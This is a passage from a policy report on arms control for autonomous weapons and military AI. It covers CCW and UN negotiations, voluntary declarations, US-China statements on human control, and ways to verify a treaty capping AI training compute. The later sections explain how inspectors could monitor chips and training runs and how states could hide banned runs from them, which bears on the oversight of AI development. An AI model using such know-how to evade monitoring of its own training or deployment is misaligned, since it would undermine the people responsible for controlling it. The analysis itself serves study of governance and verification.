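Logs would help most after an incident. The army would record each picture, each approval, the time and the operator's identity. To prevent anyone from changing the record later, it could immediately send a digital fingerprint of every entry to an international body. The fingerprints would not reveal the contents, but in an investigation the army would have to produce entries that matched them. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a scheme of this kind in 2013. Lying would take more work, since the army would have to invent false approvals at the time of each attack, before it knew which ones anyone would question. But the army could still leave an attack out of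 the log and deny that the drone was its own. Version B, which flies without a radio link, would also destroy its record when it hit the target.

Limits on place and time reduce the risk to civilians even when nobody can verify them. A version B drone that can search only a stretch of front line for 20 minutes will meet fewer civilians than one that searches a province for a day. The CCW's amended mine protocol applies the same idea by requiring scattered mines to destroy themselves. An outsider can sometimes spot a gross violation, such as a strike on a car 40 kilometres from the fighting, but will rarely know what limits the commander had set, because no army will publish its search areas during a battle.

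A ban by target type is easier to monitor because anyone who reaches the scene can see whether a drone hit a radar or a man on a bicycle. Under a rule against autonomous attacks on people, a strike on the man would not prove a violation, because an operator might have approved it. But it would give investigators grounds to ask for the log entry, and a treaty could treat failure to produce one as evidence of a breach. Armies would object that people also sit in vehicles, and that soldiers could stand next to a tank to protect it from an autonomous weapon that complied with the rule.

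Hardware limits can make a ban on autonomous weapons that target people easier to verify. A drone like the original Harpy, whose seeker responds only to radar signals, cannot pick out a person whatever software it runs, and an inspector could confirm this by examining the seeker. But most cheap attack drones find their targets with cameras, which can detect people as well as tanks.

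## Whether a ban is worth having without the major powers

The remedies for the drone problem cannot become CCW law if Russia or the United States objects. States that want binding rules can keep working within the CCW until the experts report in 2028. Or they can write a treaty elsewhere by majority vote and accept that the largest military powers will probably stay out, as they did with landmines.

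### Three places to negotiate

| Forum | Who can take part | How it decides | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW | Its 128 members | Consensus | Blinding lasers, 1995 |
| Conference called by the UN General Assembly | Every UN member | Two-thirds vote in the nuclear ban talks | Nuclear ban, 2017, about seven months after the Assembly called the talks |
| Separate conference | Any state, though it may have to endorse the aim before it can vote | Two-thirds vote | Landmines, 1997; cluster munitions, 2008, in 15 months |

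Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) makes the fullest case for leaving the CCW, whose members have no common aim and no deadline. Deciding by vote rather than consensus matters even when nearly everyone agrees. In 2017 the Netherlands cast the only vote against the nuclear ban, and under the CCW's rules that objection would have blocked it.

A separate conference needs a government willing to run it, as Canada did for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. Fortune (2021) named New Zealand, Norway, Germany and the Netherlands as possible hosts for talks on autonomous weapons. Five years later, none of them had opened negotiations. A host can limit the talks to states that endorse a ban, which keeps out states that would obstruct them but also excludes governments whose objections a workable treaty would have to address.

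The resolution that won 163 votes in the General Assembly in October 2026 asked the CCW's own members to negotiate, so the vote does not show that 163 states would leave the CCW. The Article 8 procedure might suit hesitant governments better. It would keep the talks formally within the CCW but open them to all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). In September Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 70 CCW members that supported negotiations. That might be enough to convene an Article 8 conference, though Russia could still argue that adopting a protocol requires consensus.

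### Talk of leaving after November 2026

Campaigners have predicted a move out of the CCW before. When the 2021 review conference failed, Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* called an external process "likely". *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails but hope emerges*, from the British charity UNA-UK, reported that one of its campaigners expected work on a treaty to begin in 2022, but it did not. Human Rights Watch reported that some governments had privately worried that leaving would look like bad faith while the CCW still had proposals to discuss.

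The new two-year mandate gives them the same reason to wait. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots said that starting negotiations mattered more than the choice of forum, and that willing states should go ahead without the others. But days before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked for one year of negotiations inside the CCW.

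Afterwards the ICRC said states "must find a way to deliver" on the General Assembly's call, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but it did not name another forum. A diplomat quoted in Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) complained that military powers had imposed obstacles, but took comfort that a protocol "remains a possibility". The Greek news site Infocom reports that some observers and former military officials want states to be ready for a process outside the existing UN framework, but it names no government that has proposed one.

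The governments that want a treaty seem to be giving the CCW until 2028. Waiting is defensible if they use the time to find a host for separate talks and agree on a draft, because a threat to leave the CCW works only if some government is ready to carry it out. Norway was ready in 2006, and announced its cluster munitions process on the last day of a failed CCW conference.

### The argument for going ahead

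The campaigners' case rests on four claims:

1. A clear ban makes the weapon shameful.
2. Shame makes the weapon more costly to use, even for governments outside the treaty.
3. Those governments' allies and suppliers change what they will host, buy and sell.
4. Some of the holdouts eventually join.

Human Rights Watch relies mainly on the first two, and adds that reluctant states can join later. If, for illustration, each claim had a 70 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 24 percent. But supporters don't need all four, since a treaty that changed only what allies and suppliers did would still be worth something.

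Some evidence supports the claim about allies and suppliers. After the cluster munitions ban, the United States removed its stocks from bases in Norway and Britain, which had joined the ban. Textron, the last American company making cluster bombs, stopped in 2016 and said the political climate had made export approvals hard to get. The claim that holdouts join later has held up poorly, since none of the four major powers that refused the landmine ban in 1997 has joined it.

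Horowitz, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, suggests another reason to act without the largest powers. Writing about military AI in general, he sees middle powers as choosing between leading the discussion and having no guardrails. That supports taking the initiative, but they could do so through either voluntary rules or a treaty.

### Would stigma work as it did for mines?

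Landmine campaigners could introduce diplomats to people who had lost legs, often years after a war had ended. Someone wounded by an autonomous drone has the same injuries as someone wounded by a piloted one. Observers also disagree about whether armies are using autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots says that armies are deploying them in Ukraine, while experts cited in IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* saw no evidence that fully autonomous lethal weapons were in use. Part of this disagreement is about definitions, but there was no such dispute over mines. A ban does not require visible victims, since governments banned blinding lasers with hardly any, but the United States supported that ban and did not have to be shamed into it.

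Shaming a government also requires proof of what it did. Investigators who find a mine can usually identify its type, and often its maker. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, explains that a clear ban normally helps outsiders spot and publicise violations, but she doubts that this will hold for autonomous weapons, however precisely states define them. A government accused of an autonomous strike can say that an operator approved it. Stigma might affect sales more than use, because manufacturers have to advertise their drones' capabilities to attract customers.

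Some weapons are easier to replace than others. Armies that gave up anti-personnel mines could still use artillery, anti-vehicle mines and remote-controlled charges. But a piloted drone is a poor substitute for an autonomous one under jamming, and a human gunner is a poor substitute for a ship's automatic missile defence. Crootof found that most failed bans covered weapons that were very effective and, at the time, the only way to do a particular job.

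Landmines and autonomous weapons differ most in how useful armies expect them to be. By 1997 many officers thought mines were becoming less useful, whereas the major powers expect autonomy to become more useful each year. Campaigners conclude that states must act before armies come to depend on it. Crootof's history of bombing from the air suggests that acting early may not be enough. In 1899 the powers agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, which were then nearly useless as bombers. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, aircraft were improving, and France, Germany and Russia did not sign. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same pressure if the weapons proved decisive in battle.

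Together, these differences cast more doubt on the claim that stigma would restrain states outside the treaty than on the claim that it would affect suppliers. But mine suppliers are also easier to stigmatise than suppliers of autonomous weapons, because a mine factory produces only weapons, while the cameras and processors in an autonomous drone come from companies with millions of civilian customers.

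### The case against

Crootof argues that a ban would be hard to call successful if nearly every state ratified it but the makers and users of the weapon did not. She also describes a possible snowball effect, in which each new supporter makes it easier for others to join. But she expects a treaty without the most relevant states to contribute little to customary law, which might otherwise bind states that did not join. According to Computer Weekly, even a treaty with majority support is not guaranteed to change how fast armies adopt the technology.

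A second worry is that members would be at a disadvantage in war, though how much depends heavily on where they are. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand would give up little, but Poland might have to fight an army whose drones kept attacking after both sides had jammed each other's radios. The treaty would then attract mainly the states that needed the weapons least. The disadvantage would be smaller if members could keep autonomous defences, since a country stops incoming drones with interceptors and guns, not with drones that hunt soldiers.

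Some governments also fear that a rival forum would damage the CCW, the one place where all the major military powers discuss these weapons. Human Rights Watch replies that work can continue in both and notes that the 2019 guiding principles call the CCW "an appropriate framework", not the only one.

The history of cluster munitions supports both sides. The United States opposed CCW negotiations on them in 2006 but came out in favour in June 2007, four months after Norway's process began. The competition apparently made the CCW more attractive to Washington. In 2011 the CCW's members considered a US-backed protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states, many of them already committed to the full ban, objected that it would legitimise newer models, and the proposal failed. They protected their stricter standard, but the largest owners of cluster munitions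 were left with no treaty limit on them. Members of a strict treaty on autonomous weapons could face the same decision if Russia and the United States offered a weak protocol.

A strict treaty might also lead undecided governments to refuse to join. The New Republic's *Armed Robots* argues that it would be wrong to ban research on autonomous weapons before anyone knows how much they could reduce the harm of war. A government that agrees might accept limits on use but reject a treaty that also banned development. The landmine record gives less reason to worry about lasting resentment. The United States lost the argument at Oslo, but two later presidents still brought American policy close to the treaty's rules.

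### Fighting beside allies who stay out

Many states that want a treaty have military ties to the United States. The cluster munitions convention, like the landmine treaty, forbids members to assist with the banned weapon, which could make it risky for their soldiers to serve beside an army that uses it.

Britain and other Ottawa members dealt with this by declaring that merely taking part in joint operations is not assistance. Article 21 of the cluster munitions convention lets members fight alongside outsiders who might use the weapon, but members may not use it themselves or expressly ask for it when the choice of munitions is theirs alone. They must also discourage their partners from using it. This let many NATO countries join without leaving American-led operations.

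Applying such a rule to autonomous weapons would be harder. Suppose a Belgian officer in a coalition headquarters sends an American unit to stop infantry crossing a valley, and the unit releases drones that select soldiers by themselves. She has not asked for autonomous weapons, so a clause like Article 21 would protect her. But if Belgian surveillance aircraft also supplied the pictures that the drones use to find people, Belgium would be contributing directly to each attack, and might not know whether an American operator was approving the targets.

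The treaty could require a member to ask its partner how a weapon will operate before sharing targeting data. If the partner refused to answer, the member would have to withhold data that could protect its own troops. Weapons stored on foreign bases are also a problem. The United States could remove its cluster bombs from Norway because they were physical objects in a warehouse, but a drone stored there could meet the treaty's rules until its owners changed the software.

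A generous exception for joint operations would make the treaty easier for American allies to join, but it would weaken the stigma, since members would regularly fight beside users of the weapon. The exception is probably still worth making, because without it the treaty would lose most of the countries with any influence on American policy, and that influence is much of the reason for going ahead.

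### Banning only some autonomous weapons

A narrower ban would reduce several of these difficulties. One proposal in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* is to exempt systems that protect human life by firing only at incoming munitions. Hardly anyone wants to ban these systems, but "only" would have to be defined carefully, because the latest versions of the Phalanx gun can also fire at boats and aircraft.

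The main campaign groups, like the ICRC, want to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. The ban on unpredictable weapons would be easier to accept but would change little, especially because each army would probably decide whether its own weapons were unpredictable.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would do more. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who helped to write the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argued in his 2018 book *Army of None* that such a ban would be more feasible than a general one, partly because armies have less need for machine speed against people than against missiles or vehicles. The war in Ukraine has weakened that argument, since jamming gives armies a reason other than speed to want autonomy. The ban would still let armies keep missile defences and autonomous weapons that attack radars, tanks or ships.

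The Ottawa treaty also sets a precedent that many governments have already accepted. Its members have renounced anti-personnel mines, which are crude devices that kill people without anyone approving the target. A new treaty would extend that rule to devices that move and use cameras.

The major powers might one day have their own reason to want such a rule. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them. The Pentagon gave up blinding lasers partly because it feared that cheap weapons would spread.

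But even the treaty's supporters have not agreed on this ban. More than 70 states supported the experts' draft as a starting point, but Stop Killer Robots complained in August that it did not deal with weapons that target people. A conference that added the prohibition might lose some of those states, and Russia's neighbours are the most likely to hesitate. Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty because they wanted every available means of stopping soldiers on foot, and a drone that finds soldiers by itself would serve the same purpose.

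## Military and advanced AI: what the United States, China and Russia have signed or refused

Besides autonomous weapons, militaries use AI to sort satellite images, plan supplies, suggest targets to officers and look for signs of a missile attack. No treaty limits these uses. Since 2023, governments have produced several voluntary texts and UN resolutions on military AI, and leaders have made a few statements, one of which is known mainly from an official's account of a meeting.

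### Voluntary texts, 2023 to 2026

In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held a summit on military AI in The Hague, the first of a series. Governments there, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action for little more than responsible use and further discussion. The organisers did not invite Russia.

At the summit, the United States launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it say they will check that military AI is lawful, test it, train the people who use it, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and keep the ability to switch off any system that acts in unintended ways. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Britain and France but not Russia, China or India. The first draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.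 The version that states began endorsing in November 2023 left this out, although the United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep such control.

At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, the sentence on nuclear weapons became part of a longer "blueprint for action". About 60 countries endorsed the blueprint, including the United States. China attended but did not endorse it. The nuclear sentence may have been the reason, although Xi Jinping accepted a narrower version of it two months later in talks with President Biden.

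Support then fell sharply. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the text, Reuters reported. Britain and France endorsed it, but the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while their adversaries continue. This is a reasonable explanation for why governments resist binding limits, but it explains less about A Coruña, where the text was not binding.

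The first binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, does not cover national defence (Article 3). It requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, but they need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union all signed on the opening day in September 2024. The exemptions must have made signing much easier for governments with large armed forces.

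### The United States changes its vote

The General Assembly took up military AI in 2024 with a mild resolution encouraging states to study the risks and cooperate voluntarily. In the First Committee, 165 states voted for it and only Russia and North Korea voted against, according to United Nations records. On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly approved a follow-up by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Israel and Burundi joined Russia and North Korea in voting against it. China neither opposed the text nor abstained.

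The 2025 resolution arranged three days of informal talks in Geneva, but the American delegation said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It warned of a path towards centralised control over a critical technology and over American soldiers. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists three paragraphs that went to separate votes in the committee and drew no votes against. The United States seems to have objected more to the UN holding the discussion than to most of the text.

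In the same statement, its *Explanation of vote*, the United States welcomed engagement on military AI outside the UN. Yet three months later it also declined to endorse the text of the A Coruña summit, which was held outside the UN. The change of president is the better explanation, as it is for the American vote on autonomous weapons. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, connects the new vote with President Trump's aim of "global dominance in artificial intelligence".

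Russia has been more consistent, opposing both resolutions. Its UN ambassador has said he sees no reason for further limits on military AI, according to the Russian news site 72news. India voted in favour in 2025 but abstained on two paragraphs. India (2025) explained that it considers only the laws of war, not human rights law, to apply in armed conflict.

### AI in nuclear command

On the same day, the Assembly adopted a new resolution from Mexico on AI in the systems that warn of a nuclear attack, carry orders and control nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state supported it.

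The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear weapons systems that use AI until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that AI will not initiate a decision to use these weapons on its own.

Britain, France and the United States complained jointly in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) that the text did not sufficiently reflect the possible benefits of AI, and repeated their commitment to human control. The complaint has some basis, because the only benefit the resolution mentions is AI's possible help with disarmament. Switzerland, which voted in favour, also thought the text could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. But this is a weak reason to vote against a principle that the three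 governments say they already follow. Japan had a similar concern about balance but abstained instead of voting against the resolution.

RSIS, a Singapore research institute, suggests that the nuclear powers wanted to prevent even a non-binding resolution from creating expectations about their conduct. It reports that Russia thought the General Assembly should not discuss the subject until the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. Pakistan objected that the text covered too few of the risks and ignored differences in how nuclear states run their systems. Egypt complained that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious in order to win over the nuclear powers, which still "elected to turn their back", according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

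The governments also disagree about what humans should control. On 16 November 2024, after Biden and Xi met in Peru, both governments issued written summaries affirming that humans should control "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Suppose a country's software analyzes radar data and reports twelve incoming missiles, and the president has six minutes to respond. If the president orders a launch, a human has made the decision, even if nobody had time to check the software. A government could therefore sincerely accept this wording and still let AI produce the warning that leads to a launch. The British, French and American formula is broader because it also covers actions critical to "informing" the decision, and the resolution covers the whole system.

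The Biden-Xi statement is still the only such commitment the United States and China have made together, and Russia has not joined it. The resolution put the subject back on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. That October, an Indian delegate took a position close to the Biden-Xi statement, saying that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026).

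### Two votes on civilian AI in 2026

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to approve the members of a scientific panel on AI. Russia and China voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. AP (2026) reported that an American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, said the United States would "not cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel studies risks and has no authority over AI, and two of its 40 members are Americans.

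In November the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI by 79 votes to 57, with more than 40 abstentions. The United States and the EU objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). China, India and Brazil voted for it. The Russian technology site CNews reports that the draft opposes letting a few companies and countries monopolise AI, and explicitly excludes military uses. Russia can therefore campaign for international cooperation on AI without accepting any limit on its own military's use of it. The full Assembly was due to vote in December.

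### Washington and Beijing in 2026

On 21 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he and his Chinese counterpart had agreed to set up a "U.S.-China AI Dialogue". The United States had also proposed that the two countries notify each other about AI problems. On 24 September, the day Xi visited the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave "Super Intelligence", his name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China did too. Xi then called publicly for AI to stay "always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

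Trump and Xi agreed at the summit to set up an AI safety channel, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said they also agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Before the summit, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies had said that a hotline's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it. A hotline can stop an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

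Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". China's official news agency gave a vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both versions. Voice of America reported that Bessent's version did not appear in any written statement after the talks. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

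Bessent's two sentences are not quite consistent. "Any military decisions" would include an autonomous drone's attack on a single truck, while "major military actions" probably would not. The narrower version is more believable, because only two months earlier American negotiators in Geneva had helped delete the rule on human approval of targets identified by an algorithm.

| Date | Commitment | Form | United States | China | Russia |
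|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Call to action, The Hague | Written, voluntary | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| November 2023 | US political declaration | Written, voluntary | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |
| September 2024 | Seoul blueprint | Written, voluntary | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention | Treaty, excludes defence | Signed | Not signed | Not signed |
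| November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written summaries by both governments | Affirmed | Affirmed | Not involved |
| February 2026 | A Coruña text | Written, voluntary | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Not endorsed |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and safety channel | Announced, without detailed terms | Agreed | Agreed | Not involved |
| November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's oral account | Agreed, by that account | Agreed, by that account | Not involved |

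### What a treaty on advanced AI would limit

None of these commitments limits how capable AI may become. Some researchers want a treaty that does, because they fear systems that nobody could control, or a lead so large that one country could dominate the rest. The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban large training runs and some kinds of AI research.

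Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations that gradually adjust the model to fit its data. Treaty writers favor limits on the total number of calculations, called training compute, because it depends on physical equipment. Scher and colleagues propose banning training that uses more than 10^24 operations, well below what the leading companies use.

The equipment needed can be estimated roughly. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its best, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a real training run. With its share of servers and cooling, each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts. A run lasting 100 days would then need the following:

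| Training run | H100 chips | Electric power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^26 operations | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |

Newer chips are faster, so fewer would be needed today. A building that uses 40 megawatts, enough for a small town, needs large power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. A site using 0.4 megawatts could be an ordinary office block, so a state can learn less about its rival from outside if the limit is lower.

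### What inspectors could count

Chips are the easiest part of advanced AI to count at the source. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC produces most of those chips. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and later check that it was where its owner said. Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Chinese factories also make AI chips, so inspectors would need access there too.

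*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten ways of finding undeclared data centres and illegal training runs, including satellite images, electricity use, customs records and visits. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. By the same rough arithmetic, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so someone hiding a group that small would gain little.

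Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it is training. The developer would keep a record of the data and settings. Inspectors would pick some chips at random, rerun short stretches of the recorded training and check whether the fingerprints match. They would need to examine only a few chips, because a large run uses so many. If a banned run occupied 2,900 of the 40,000 chips in a building, a random sample of 40 would include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time.

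Other things are practically impossible to count. A researcher can memorize a better training method and take it elsewhere. A finished model is a file that can be copied. One with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, takes up about a terabyte if each takes one byte, so it fits on a portable drive. If someone steals or publishes it, inspecting chip factories won't get it back. A model that a company trained to write software may also later help an army plan attacks, and no one could tell this from the record of its training.

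### Why compute is an incomplete measure

A limit on compute restrains what AI models can do only while more capable models need more compute. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that were more capable than any earlier model. A treaty with a limit of 10^26 operations might have looked strict a few years ago, but it would not have restricted those models.

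*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. To keep capability constant, the members would have to cut the limit by more than four-fifths every year. Each cut would bring smaller and less visible data centres under the treaty, and would need the consent of governments whose companies wanted to use them. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better algorithms, but that ban would be much harder to verify than the limit on chips.

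Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of his company's training compute had typically been too high. If outsiders misjudge the compute used by a well-known American company, intelligence agencies may do little better with a secret Chinese or American project. Still, he called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers use it to test new algorithms, so limiting the total number of chips might also slow algorithmic progress. Limiting the size of single training runs would do this less reliably, because a laboratory could use the same chips for thousands of smaller experiments.

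### Inspecting a data centre with a military customer

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^25 operations, and foreign inspectors visit a data centre with 50,000 H100 chips. Civilian customers use 40,000 of them. The other 10,000 are in a locked hall, where the country's army uses them to analyse satellite pictures and plan supplies. Real cloud companies do serve both civilian and military customers.

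Shavit's sampling would work in the civilian halls if the chips had the right features and the companies trusted the inspectors with fingerprints of their models. The simplest way to protect the army would be to keep inspectors out of its hall. But 10,000 chips can complete a banned training run in about 29 days, so this exemption would allow the kind of project the treaty was meant to prevent.

Inspectors who examine everything learn far more than whether the army is training a forbidden model. The training pictures show what the army looks for, and the model shows which camouflage would fool it. A sudden rise in activity might reveal that the army is preparing an operation, and the layout of the power and cooling equipment shows how to shut the hall down. The host would therefore refuse such an inspection, even if it was obeying the treaty. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off, which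 is particularly awkward here because the same machines hold both the evidence of compliance and the military secrets.

Negotiators could limit what inspectors see, for example by keeping the exempt hall small. A banned run on only 100 chips would take nearly eight years, so inspectors could safely leave the hall alone if they knew it was the only one. But few large armies will want to limit themselves to 100 chips.

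Inspectors could also check the cables between chips, because chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, Kulp and colleagues consider chips that can communicate quickly only within a fixed group. An inspector could check the connections between groups without seeing any data. This limit would hinder large training runs but not most image analysis. However, researchers are learning to train models over slower connections. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, cut communication between groups of chips by a factor of about 500 in tests on small models.

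The third possibility is a sealed computer inside the hall that reruns samples of the army's work and reports only "permitted" or "forbidden". It would resemble the X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory. The host would worry that the computer was secretly sending out data, and the inspectors would worry that the host had altered it. To reassure each other, the two sides could build it together from simple parts and each take apart randomly chosen spare copies. This might work eventually, but nobody has demonstrated it in a military data centre.

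### Optimists and sceptics

The most careful optimistic study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, concludes that states could eventually verify compliance with rules on AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips. It describes six largely independent methods, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. A violator would have to defeat all six at once. If each method had only a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, and they were fully independent, the chance that at least one caught it would be about 88 percent. That figure depends on the methods being independent, and one well-organised deception might defeat several. The technical methods also need more development before governments can rely on them.

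Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in their "dead zone". They argue that any sign of a military purpose will probably be hidden in the code, and that opening one system to inspection could expose others. They expect these two problems to "doom the prospects for cooperation", even after states better understand what the technology can do.

Optimists can reply that a limit on all large training runs avoids the first difficulty, because inspectors would not need to tell military runs from civilian ones. Similarly, American and Soviet negotiators in 1972 counted launchers because they could not count missiles. The reply is sound on this point, but governments would have to give up more under such a treaty, since it would restrain their most valuable civilian companies as well as their armies. The limit also would not solve the second difficulty, as the example of the locked hall shows.

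Even with perfect inspection, the United States and China would still have to agree on who gives up more. A freeze on each country's stock of chips would suit the United States, which has more of the best ones and, according to Bessent, will restrict sales of advanced chips to China. An equal limit on the size of training runs would suit China better, because it would stop the United States from using its extra chips to build larger models. According to CNews, Trump told the UN in September that the United States was far ahead and meant to stay there. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "some major powers" of trying to preserve their superiority through monopoly. Neither remark suggests that either government is close to accepting the limit the other prefers.

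For technologies like this, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do rather than what they possess. A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions and a channel for reporting accidents both fit that advice. They acknowledge that, under such rules, other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable if a faulty program disrupts a port, but much less so if the violation leads to a mistaken nuclear launch or involves a system that its makers can no longer switch off.
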